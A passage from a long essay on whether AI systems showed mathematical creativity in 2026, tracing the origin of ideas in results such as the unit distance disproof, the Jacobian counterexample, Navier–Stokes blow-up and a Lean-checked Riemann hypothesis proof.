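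The systems still had to recognise that the paper was relevant and adapt its proof to a different kind of surface, which is a useful research skill. The second half of the problem was to show that strips only slightly longer than √3 will work. ProofCouncil did this with a construction of six triangles that surprised the reviewers. Its solution, which combined a borrowed idea with one that may have been new, received one passing grade.

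The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Larry Guth's geometry problem took him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that on some of the unsolved problems AI never found a clever idea in the human proof, while on others it had the right approach but could not complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems might be further from published work rather than harder. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s article, reports both Schmitt's and Williams's comments.

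### Open problems

An open problem has no known solution for a machine to copy. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of such problems whose solutions a program can check.

But some problems are open only because few people have tried them. Xie and colleagues came across one while building their benchmark. An earlier project had left open whether there is an infinite set in which two related equations hold. Two standard theorem provers showed that there is one by mechanically deriving consequences until no new ones appeared. The result was new in history, but few people would call the process creative.

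Success rates on open problems are also hard to calculate. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warns that unreported failures badly bias most public evidence about AI in mathematics, and that people often leave out the cost and the human help. A website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to check them. Recording every attempt on a fixed list of open problems would remove some of the bias from unreported failures.

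### Can a test isolate creativity?

None of these tests fully separates creativity from knowledge and computing power. ALPS rules out copied answers but may reward a better search program. First Proof uses unpublished problems, but the key idea may already be published, as it was for the Möbius band. Turning off web search doesn't help much, because the model may have learned the idea in training.

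The best available method seems to be for experts to read each proof and look for its ideas in earlier work. Referees did this for the second batch of First Proof, and their comments are more informative about creativity than the scores. But this method is slow and still leaves doubts about where ideas came from. On a computability problem, referees thought two solutions might have drawn on work by the mathematician Dan Turetsky, partly because the problem shared keywords with the title of one of his papers, but they couldn't be sure because neither solution mentioned him.

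The second batch suggests that relying on published ideas hinders automation mainly on problems far from any published work, and the third suggests that AI systems can now solve at least some research problems of many kinds. But in all these tests, a person chose the question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider the ability to find good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but in June 2026 they had no concrete proposal for testing this ability.

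## Where did the ideas in well-studied AI solutions come from?

To judge whether an AI system had an idea of its own, we need to know what people gave it, what it added and what was already published. Mathematicians have worked out much of this for five cases between 2023 and July 2026.

### Cap sets

In 2023, FunSearch found a record-size cap set in eight dimensions. Brute force could not have found it, because the 3^8 = 6,561 strings in eight dimensions form 2^6,561 possible collections. People chose the problem, wrote the program that builds a set from a ranking of the strings, and decided to score each set by its size. The language model wrote and revised only the ranking rule.

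No one had found this cap set before, so the model can't have copied it. But it is hard to say where the idea came from, because the model never proposed a cap set directly. The successful ranking rule developed through many small changes, and nobody planned it.

Sometimes people also have to make the discovery themselves, by working out what is interesting about an example the AI produced. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a project in which five mathematicians studied the ways to order a deck of cards. They used AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that also improves programs by trial and selection, to look for pairs of orderings with the largest possible d-invariant, a measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code to find such pairs. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of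 cards was a power of 2. The group then worked out that the orderings between the two in such a pair formed a cube in many dimensions. They had not been looking for cubes, and one of them said the structure had gone unnoticed for 50 years.

Most results of this method are more modest. Another team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them. One team member, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have matched any one of the results in a few months.

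### Erdős problems with published answers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that his site marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted his post.

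These finds were useful, but they were not creative products, because other people had published the results first. Igor Pak, a mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT was "fantastic" at finding references and connections that Google Scholar misses because it does not search by meaning. Automating research requires automating this kind of reading too. The episode also showed that listing a problem as open is weak evidence that a solution to it is new.

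AI systems have since produced new proofs for other Erdős problems. According to Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026), some of these proofs mostly reused techniques from the literature, but the proof of problem 1196 was different.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Mathematicians measure the size of such a set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over all its members *a*, using natural logarithms. The total for the primes is about 1.64. Erdős proved in 1935 that the totals for all primitive sets stay below one fixed limit (except the set {1}, for which the formula is undefined).

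In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the limit drops to 1 for sets of large numbers, meaning that if every member is at least *x*, the total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The best upper bound before 2026 was about 1.40, proved by Jared Duker Lichtman.

In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof. Several commenters cited by Castelvecchi said that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. GPT kept to the original formulation. Terence Tao pointed out that its proof nevertheless contained an implicit link between whole numbers and probability.

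Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, made that link explicit. Take a number *n* and divide it by a randomly chosen prime, or power of a prime, that goes into it. Choose each power of the prime *p* with probability log *p* / log *n*. For example, we can divide 12 by 2, 4 or 3, and the probabilities add up to 1 because

log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

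The next number is therefore 6 (with a probability of about 28%), 3 (about 28%) or 4 (about 44%). Repeating the step gives a chain in which each number divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set.

One version of the proof runs the process in reverse, starting at 1 and multiplying at random. The probabilities are chosen so that the chain's chance of ever reaching *n* is very close to 1/(*n* log *n*) when *n* is large. No chain can reach two members of a primitive set, so the chances of reaching its members add up to at most 1. If all the members are large, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over the set can then be only slightly more than 1, as the conjecture claims.

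Most of the ideas were old. The equation with logarithms is a basic identity in number theory. David Lubell used random chains in 1966 to bound families of sets in which no set contains another, and Alexeev and colleagues say that their arguments generalise his. Even Erdős's 1935 proof can be read as using a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. This gives a limit of about 1.78. The argument cannot give a better limit without using more information, because it also applies to a wider class of sets for which 1.78 is the best possible. The new step was to choose the factor at random with the right probabilities, which specialists seem to have overlooked since 1935.

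GPT-5.4 Pro settled another 1966 conjecture in a similar autonomous run. People contributed more to a new, shorter proof of a theorem that Lichtman had already proved, supplying the chain and suggesting two of the key estimates. They also wrote and checked the final versions of all the proofs. A computer has checked a version of the main proof in Lean. One author lists OpenAI as his affiliation, but most do not.

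Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had never considered because of taste and convention. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had been unimpressed by AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems, told Castelvecchi that this one was "reasonably interesting".

### Unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2*n* pairs. One can do better by choosing another distance and rescaling. For example,

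65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²,

so most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65. (There are 16 because each pair of numbers can come in either order and each number can be positive or negative.) Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all of these into unit distances, and gives about 8*n* pairs.

Erdős used larger numbers with more such representations to get *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, for some constant *c*. The *c*/log log *n* term shrinks to zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough.

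Bloom included this problem in a "Top 10" of Erdős problems in April 2026, partly to answer people who had concluded from AI's easier successes that all the problems were trivial. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians explained and assessed the disproof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding system.

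The construction starts by treating points in the plane as complex numbers. The grid then consists of the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. In this system the prime 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5,

which has length 1. Two points that differ by this number are 1 unit apart. Each additional prime that splits gives more numbers of length 1, but it also requires a larger grid.

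The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field extends the fractions with solutions to polynomial equations, and its degree measures its size. The proof uses fields of degree 2*f*, in which each number has *f* coordinates, each a complex number. The field's version of whole numbers, divided by a fixed denominator, forms a grid in the space of these coordinates. The proof takes the grid points in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives points in the plane. In these fields, if one coordinate of a number has length 1, they all do. Adding such a number to a grid point therefore moves each coordinate by a distance of only 1, and often leaves the point inside the region.

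As *f* grows, a fixed prime can split into more and more factors. In a simplified version with one prime, the number of elements of length 1 is at least

(*k* + 1)^*f* / *h*,

where *k* is a whole number we can choose and *h*, the class number, measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the field. The fields have to be chosen so that *h* does not grow too fast. If they are, and *k* is large enough, there are fixed numbers *A* and *B*, with *B* greater than *A*, such that the construction has at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f*/2 pairs at unit distance. With *N* points, this means at least

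½ *N*^(log *B* / log *A*)

pairs. The exponent is greater than 1 and does not shrink as *f* grows, so the conjecture is false.

In the mathematicians' version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin soon raised it to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The best upper bound is still *n*^(4/3), which dates from 1984.

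Much of this was already in the literature. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to get infinite sequences of suitable fields, and later mathematicians arranged for infinitely many primes to split in them. People had also used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument similar to the one that produces the elements of length 1. Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree grow without limit was new to this problem.

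One reason no number theorist had tried this is that most people believed Erdős and looked for a proof. Sawin also points out that people looking for a counterexample would naturally start by replacing the ordinary grid with one from another fixed number field. This gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but found the idea "very scary" because such arguments are hard to control and often fail.

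The model's written reasoning gives some evidence of how it got past this. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, says the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples, went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. At one point it wrote that number fields "deserve a closer look". The proof was valid but more complicated than necessary, since it used many primes where Sawin needed only one. Melanie Matchett Wood also criticises the model's paper for not citing closely related work.

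Two groups have since formalised the proof in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that both assumed the same two older theorems without proving them, so the check covers the new argument but not those theorems.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) can be undone by subtracting *x*² from the second number. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone within a small enough region around any point. For polynomial maps on the complex numbers, a determinant that is never zero must be constant. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is that another polynomial map can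 then undo the whole map.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. Anyone can check both facts with some algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

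Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture, according to a New Scientist article quoted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*. Some had also worked out properties that any counterexample must have. For maps with two variables, *Increasing the degree of a possible counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2022) raised the minimum degree of a counterexample from 100 to 108. The new map has degree 7 but uses three variables, so the two-variable conjecture is still open.

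Terence Tao explained the counterexample on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He thinks brute force is unlikely to have found it. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables can have 120 coefficients, and the map's three polynomials would have to satisfy more than a thousand equations in their coefficients for the Jacobian determinant to be constant. This rules out trying coefficients blindly, but not a search that starts from a promising form.

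Tao's explanation uses the fact that a cubic polynomial can usually be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. For instance, *t*³ − 6*t*² + 11*t* − 6 equals each of these products:

- (*t* − 1)(*t*² − 5*t* + 6)
- (*t* − 2)(*t*² − 4*t* + 3)
- (*t* − 3)(*t*² − 3*t* + 2).

The map that multiplies the two factors together sends all three pairs to the same cubic, so it can't be undone. But if we already know roughly which pair we started with, we can recover the exact pair from the cubic, as long as the two factors have no root in common. So the map can be undone locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample requires.

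The conjecture, however, is about maps on ordinary space, and the pairs of factors form a different kind of space. Tao fixes the scale of the factors with an equation that also prevents them from sharing a root. He then keeps only the pairs whose product has one particular coefficient equal to 1. Three freely chosen numbers describe each remaining pair through polynomial formulas, so these pairs form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Rewriting the multiplication map in terms of these numbers gives Alpöge's map, apart from simple changes of variable. Tao can verify this step by calculation but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why it works.

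Other mathematicians also found structure behind the formula. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples one day after the announcement, and Speyer with a geometric explanation three days later. In Speyer's account, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangent lines can pass through one point, so the point alone doesn't determine which line it came from. Gao extended the construction to every dimension above two.

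These explanations came afterwards, so they don't show how the model found the map. In the announcement, Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, and the model with work that led to the map. The announcement doesn't make clear how much Alpöge guided the search or how many attempts failed. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Mathew said that one can check the result, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

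### Combination, exploration or transformation?

The answers to Erdős problems that the system found in published work don't fit any of Boden's three kinds of creativity, because the system didn't come up with them. FunSearch's cap set fits exploratory creativity best, if it counts as creative at all, because people fixed the space of programs and the scoring method in advance.

The solution to Problem 1196 looks like combinational creativity, because it joins a familiar identity to a way of counting that people had used elsewhere. Lichtman's chess comparison suggests exploration instead, since an unusual opening still follows the rules of chess. There is also some case for transformation, because the method has given specialists a new way to think about primitive sets, and Alexeev and colleagues used it to prove a corrected version of a conjecture that many saw as unifying the area. But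 people did much of that later work, and the new method didn't require changing the accepted rules of number theory.

The experts disagree most about the unit distance disproof. Shankar says it changes the usual approach twice, first by fixing the primes and varying the field, then by letting the degree grow. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was less surprised once he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He attributes the success to patience and broad technical knowledge. Shankar's description would place the disproof close to transformation, while Bloom's would make it exploration. The disproof also applies advanced number theory to a geometry problem, so combination seems the safest label.

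Timothy Gowers tried to estimate how large an idea the disproof needed. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by roughly

2^*k* + *t*,

where *k* is the length, in bits, of the hints an expert would need and *t* is the time the expert would then take to finish. The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2^*k* possible ones. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks they add up to a fairly short list, even allowing for how surprising the first one was. His hunch is that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would have needed a much longer one. He calls this speculation, and he still would have recommended the disproof to a leading journal without hesitation.

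Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's solution. Even if she is right, people would first have had to decide that a counterexample was worth looking for, which was part of what the model contributed. Tsimerman's experience also gives some reason to doubt her claim, since he had briefly looked for one and made no progress. He warns that it is tempting to call any proof obvious once it is complete.

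The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is clearly a creative product, because it is new, surprising and valuable. The process that produced it is harder to classify. Tao's version combines the factorisation of polynomials with a question about maps, but the model may have found the formula another way. If it searched among polynomials of a promising form, that would be exploration. The counterexample overturned a widely held belief, but finding it did not require new rules for what counts as a polynomial map, so the process is not a clear case of transformation either.

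## What do the mass releases and Millennium Prize claims of 2026 show?

Mathematicians could trace the ideas in the unit distance disproof because they had one readable argument and time to study it. From August 2026, AI companies announced results in batches, and people working with AI claimed to have settled two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

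### Ten results, then 722 manuscripts

On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. One was the first example of a group that is not sofic. Roughly, a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as we like. The whole numbers under addition are sofic, because adding 1 looks like moving one place around a ring of a million points, until we have gone all the way round. Whether every group is sofic had been an open question for about 30 years, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* by the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), who says the group theory is beyond him. Another of the ten was a lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers that grows faster than exponentially. A multicolour Ramsey number is the smallest number of points for which every colouring of the lines between them, with a given number of colours, contains a one-coloured pattern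 such as a triangle.

In the same month, an internal Claude model found that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means complex-number coordinates on its small regions can be made to fit together. This answered a question that goes back to Heinz Hopf. The proof is about 120 pages long, and Claude translated all of it into Lean. Yang-Hui He believes mathematicians now accept the result, mainly because of the Lean version.

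OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results instead. Some of the papers report only partial progress. Yang-Hui He says mathematicians generally agree that the quality ranges from work worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to claims that are "simply wrong". OpenAI had not put all the proofs into Lean.

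These totals leave out failed attempts, so they give no success rate. They also say little about the number of new ideas, since one idea can settle several problems and a solution can reuse an old method. A better guide to the success rate is Epoch AI's fixed list of open problems, whose proposers and referees rated the importance of each problem in advance. Yang-Hui He gives these figures for autumn 2026:

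| Rating | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

Of the ten solved problems, AI alone solved five, and people working with AI solved the other five, including both of those in the top two groups. About four in five problems on the list were still open. The numbers are too small to tell whether AI does worse on more important problems.

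### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", that is, stop being smooth after a finite time. The official statement lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Alternatives A and B are that smooth flows with no outside force never blow up, while C and D are that a flow can blow up, with a smooth force allowed.

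On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model it used only as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and that the company did not intend to claim the prize. The manuscript is 166 pages long, according to *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean.

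Even with a force allowed, it is hard to find a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth. We can take almost any flow that blows up and define *f* as whatever makes the equation true, but that force will usually blow up too. For the force to stay smooth, the terms that become infinite must cancel each other exactly.

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released similar results for other fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Tao (2026) called their work "a remarkable achievement" and said they had extended "one of the major promising approaches", which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, far enough to make the force completely smooth. AI contributed significantly to the arguments, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks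 reworking into an acceptable form.

### Blow-up without a force

On 20 November, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) removed the force from the Euler result. The flow starts as a simple shear, in which layers of fluid slide past one another. The paper adds a small ripple near one point, and the shear strengthens it. That ripple then strengthens a finer one, and so on without end. All these stages fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1.

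The fluid's speed stays bounded, but its vorticity, which measures how fast it spins locally, becomes infinite at the central point. This is possible because a ripple's vorticity depends on the product of its speed and frequency. If successive ripples had speeds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 and frequencies of 8, 64 and 512, the products would be 4, 16 and 64.

In the earlier constructions, the force introduced each new ripple and absorbed the errors. Without a force, the starting velocity has to contain everything, and the flow may amplify errors along with the ripples. Alpöge and colleagues deal with this by choosing where each particle of fluid should end up, then working out the starting velocity that takes it there.

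Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a Navier–Stokes result that day. The title of a post by Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a singularity without a force, and Understanding AI calls it stronger than OpenAI's result. It would be stronger because zero counts as a smooth force, so a flow that meets the official conditions and blows up without a force proves C or D and also refutes A or B.

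Tao listed the day's three results in order of how well people had digested them, with the Euler proof first. He called that proof human-readable and gave a link to a version in Lean.

As of December 2026, neither Navier–Stokes claim had official recognition. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and the solution has won general acceptance. These rules make an award before late 2028 impossible. It is also unclear whether specialists will accept the November result as the full answer to the unforced problem.

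### The Riemann hypothesis

The third result of 20 November concerned prime numbers. The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which makes sense when *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

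These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, and it is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly the square root of the number we count up to, times a logarithmic factor.

Anthropic had already reported progress in August, after asking an unreleased Claude model to work on the hypothesis. The model didn't prove it, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros that lie in the right place from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* gives unusually full figures for the attempt: the model tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 helper agents, and wrote 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect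 these techniques to lead to a proof.

Three months later, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a proof. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he wrote that a full written version had come to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke.

The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and help count primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

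Volunteers checked the archive within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement and the proof are correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the archive without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem matches Mathlib's statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory.

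In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker processed the proof in 28 minutes.

The proof could still be wrong if every checker has a flaw that lets the same mistake through. This is unlikely because programmers have written versions of the checker in several different languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. It is therefore reasonable to treat the Riemann hypothesis as proved. The Clay Institute still listed it as unsolved after the checks, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*, but the institute's rules would keep it listed that way for at least two years regardless of the results.

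### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

It is much less clear who had the main ideas. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. There the task is to limit the number *N* of solutions to an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero at every solution with multiplicity at least *M*, in the way that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A non-zero polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counted with multiplicity, so

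*N* × *M* ≤ *D*.

For example, if the degree is 1,000 and the multiplicity is 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. Stepanov checked the multiplicity by taking derivatives, a technique that does not work for ordinary whole numbers.

The new proof replaces it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn highly symmetrical functions of one kind into functions of another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge had the idea of using this chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker instead reports that Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the chain. If the Hindustan Times account is right, a person had at least half of the central idea.

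Alpöge's account may not settle the matter. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but also that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He also works for Anthropic, whose shares had started trading the day before, though he said that a cynical reading of the timing would be false. Readers have to trust him about who did what, though not about the Lean checks.

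The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. The announcement did not name the version of Claude he used. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which draws on the Washington Post, notes that the amount of computing was also unclear at first. We therefore can't compare this work with the August attempt, or say how many approaches failed.

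Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Yang-Hui He had made the similar point that nearly all of the summer's results began with serious mathematicians who knew what to ask and could recognise an answer.

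### Why a checked proof can leave its ideas unknown

Lean's kernel checks a textbook step and a completely new step in the same way. To tell whether a proof contains a new method, someone has to understand the argument and compare it with earlier work.

A 17-million-line proof could contain many new ideas or hardly any, because the archive relies only on Mathlib and has to prove every other theorem it uses, however old. Mathlib still has large gaps. In January 2026 it did not define the Bessel functions, which physicists use constantly. Shortly before his September lecture, Yang-Hui He learned that Claude had completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof took about 14 million lines, although Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

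Shorter versions should make the question easier to answer. Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. At 40 lines a page, that is about 1,900 pages, which is long, but a group of specialists could study it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that some Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof by about the start of December.

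### New methods or known ones pushed further?

Specialists have commented most on the fluid results, which they mainly see as extensions of known methods. In *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026), Laín-Sanclemente, who works with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, describes two main ways to prove blow-up. In a self-similar solution, the flow keeps the same shape as it shrinks towards a point. In a vortex layer cascade, each layer of swirling fluid strengthens a finer one. He lists Alpöge, Buckmaster and OpenAI among those who have used the cascade. He may have a different OpenAI paper in mind, because *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) describes the company's Navier–Stokes flow as a self-similar collapse. On either description, OpenAI used an existing general strategy.

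Alpöge and colleagues also say that their Euler proof follows the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They build it from a type of wave that Alex Craik and William Criminale described, and they connect the method of fixing final positions to earlier work by Vladimir Arnold and Yann Brenier. By combining these pieces, they still removed a force that earlier versions of the cascade needed to produce smooth blow-up. This looks like what Boden calls combinational creativity, but we can't tell from Tao's phrase "heavy AI assistance" whether a person or a model saw how the pieces would fit.

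Opinion on the Riemann proof is less settled. Alpöge expects the chain of theta lifts to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to "the new ideas in this proof", though their checks could not have shown that it has any. About a week after the announcement, Understanding AI said that the proof was too long and rough to tell whether it offered ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, pointed out that proving a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, and that people still had to find the essential ideas in the code. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist, was confident that mathematicians would get an explanation they could follow.

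A remark by Tao gives one indirect reason to expect something new. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If they are right, any correct proof must contain one or the other. But he said this before anyone had a proof to examine, and experts can be wrong, as most were about the unit distance conjecture. The reports so far point more to a new connection than to a new type of mathematics, because Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old.

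A second proof may help show how much novelty the problem required. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI, and released an unfinished draft of about 900 pages on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford who supervised Masullo's doctorate, said the draft takes a completely different approach and is credible, with no major gaps, but Defector reports that substantial gaps remained. Conrad also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. This criticism concerns Alpöge's conduct, and the proof could still contain a brilliant idea.

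If specialists find a new idea in Alpöge's proof and can trace it to Claude, the claim that current AI lacks creativity will be very hard to defend, at least in mathematics. The argument that creativity limits the automation of research would gain support only if the decisive idea came from Alpöge, and that support would rest on a single case.

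## Do these systems have ideas, or do they search more widely?

In August 2026 a Claude model working on the Riemann hypothesis tried 650 ideas that failed. A sceptic could say that a well-read system that keeps trying will eventually find something, and that this takes persistence rather than creativity. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), published on 12 August, gives a careful version of this view. Parts of the post are already out of date, as Gowers expected.

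### Why were the famous results counterexamples?

Gowers noticed that almost all the famous problems AI had solved by then needed an example or a counterexample rather than a proof of a general claim. The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, the non-sofic group and the new bound on Ramsey numbers all fit this pattern. Models had also proved general theorems, but mostly less important ones.

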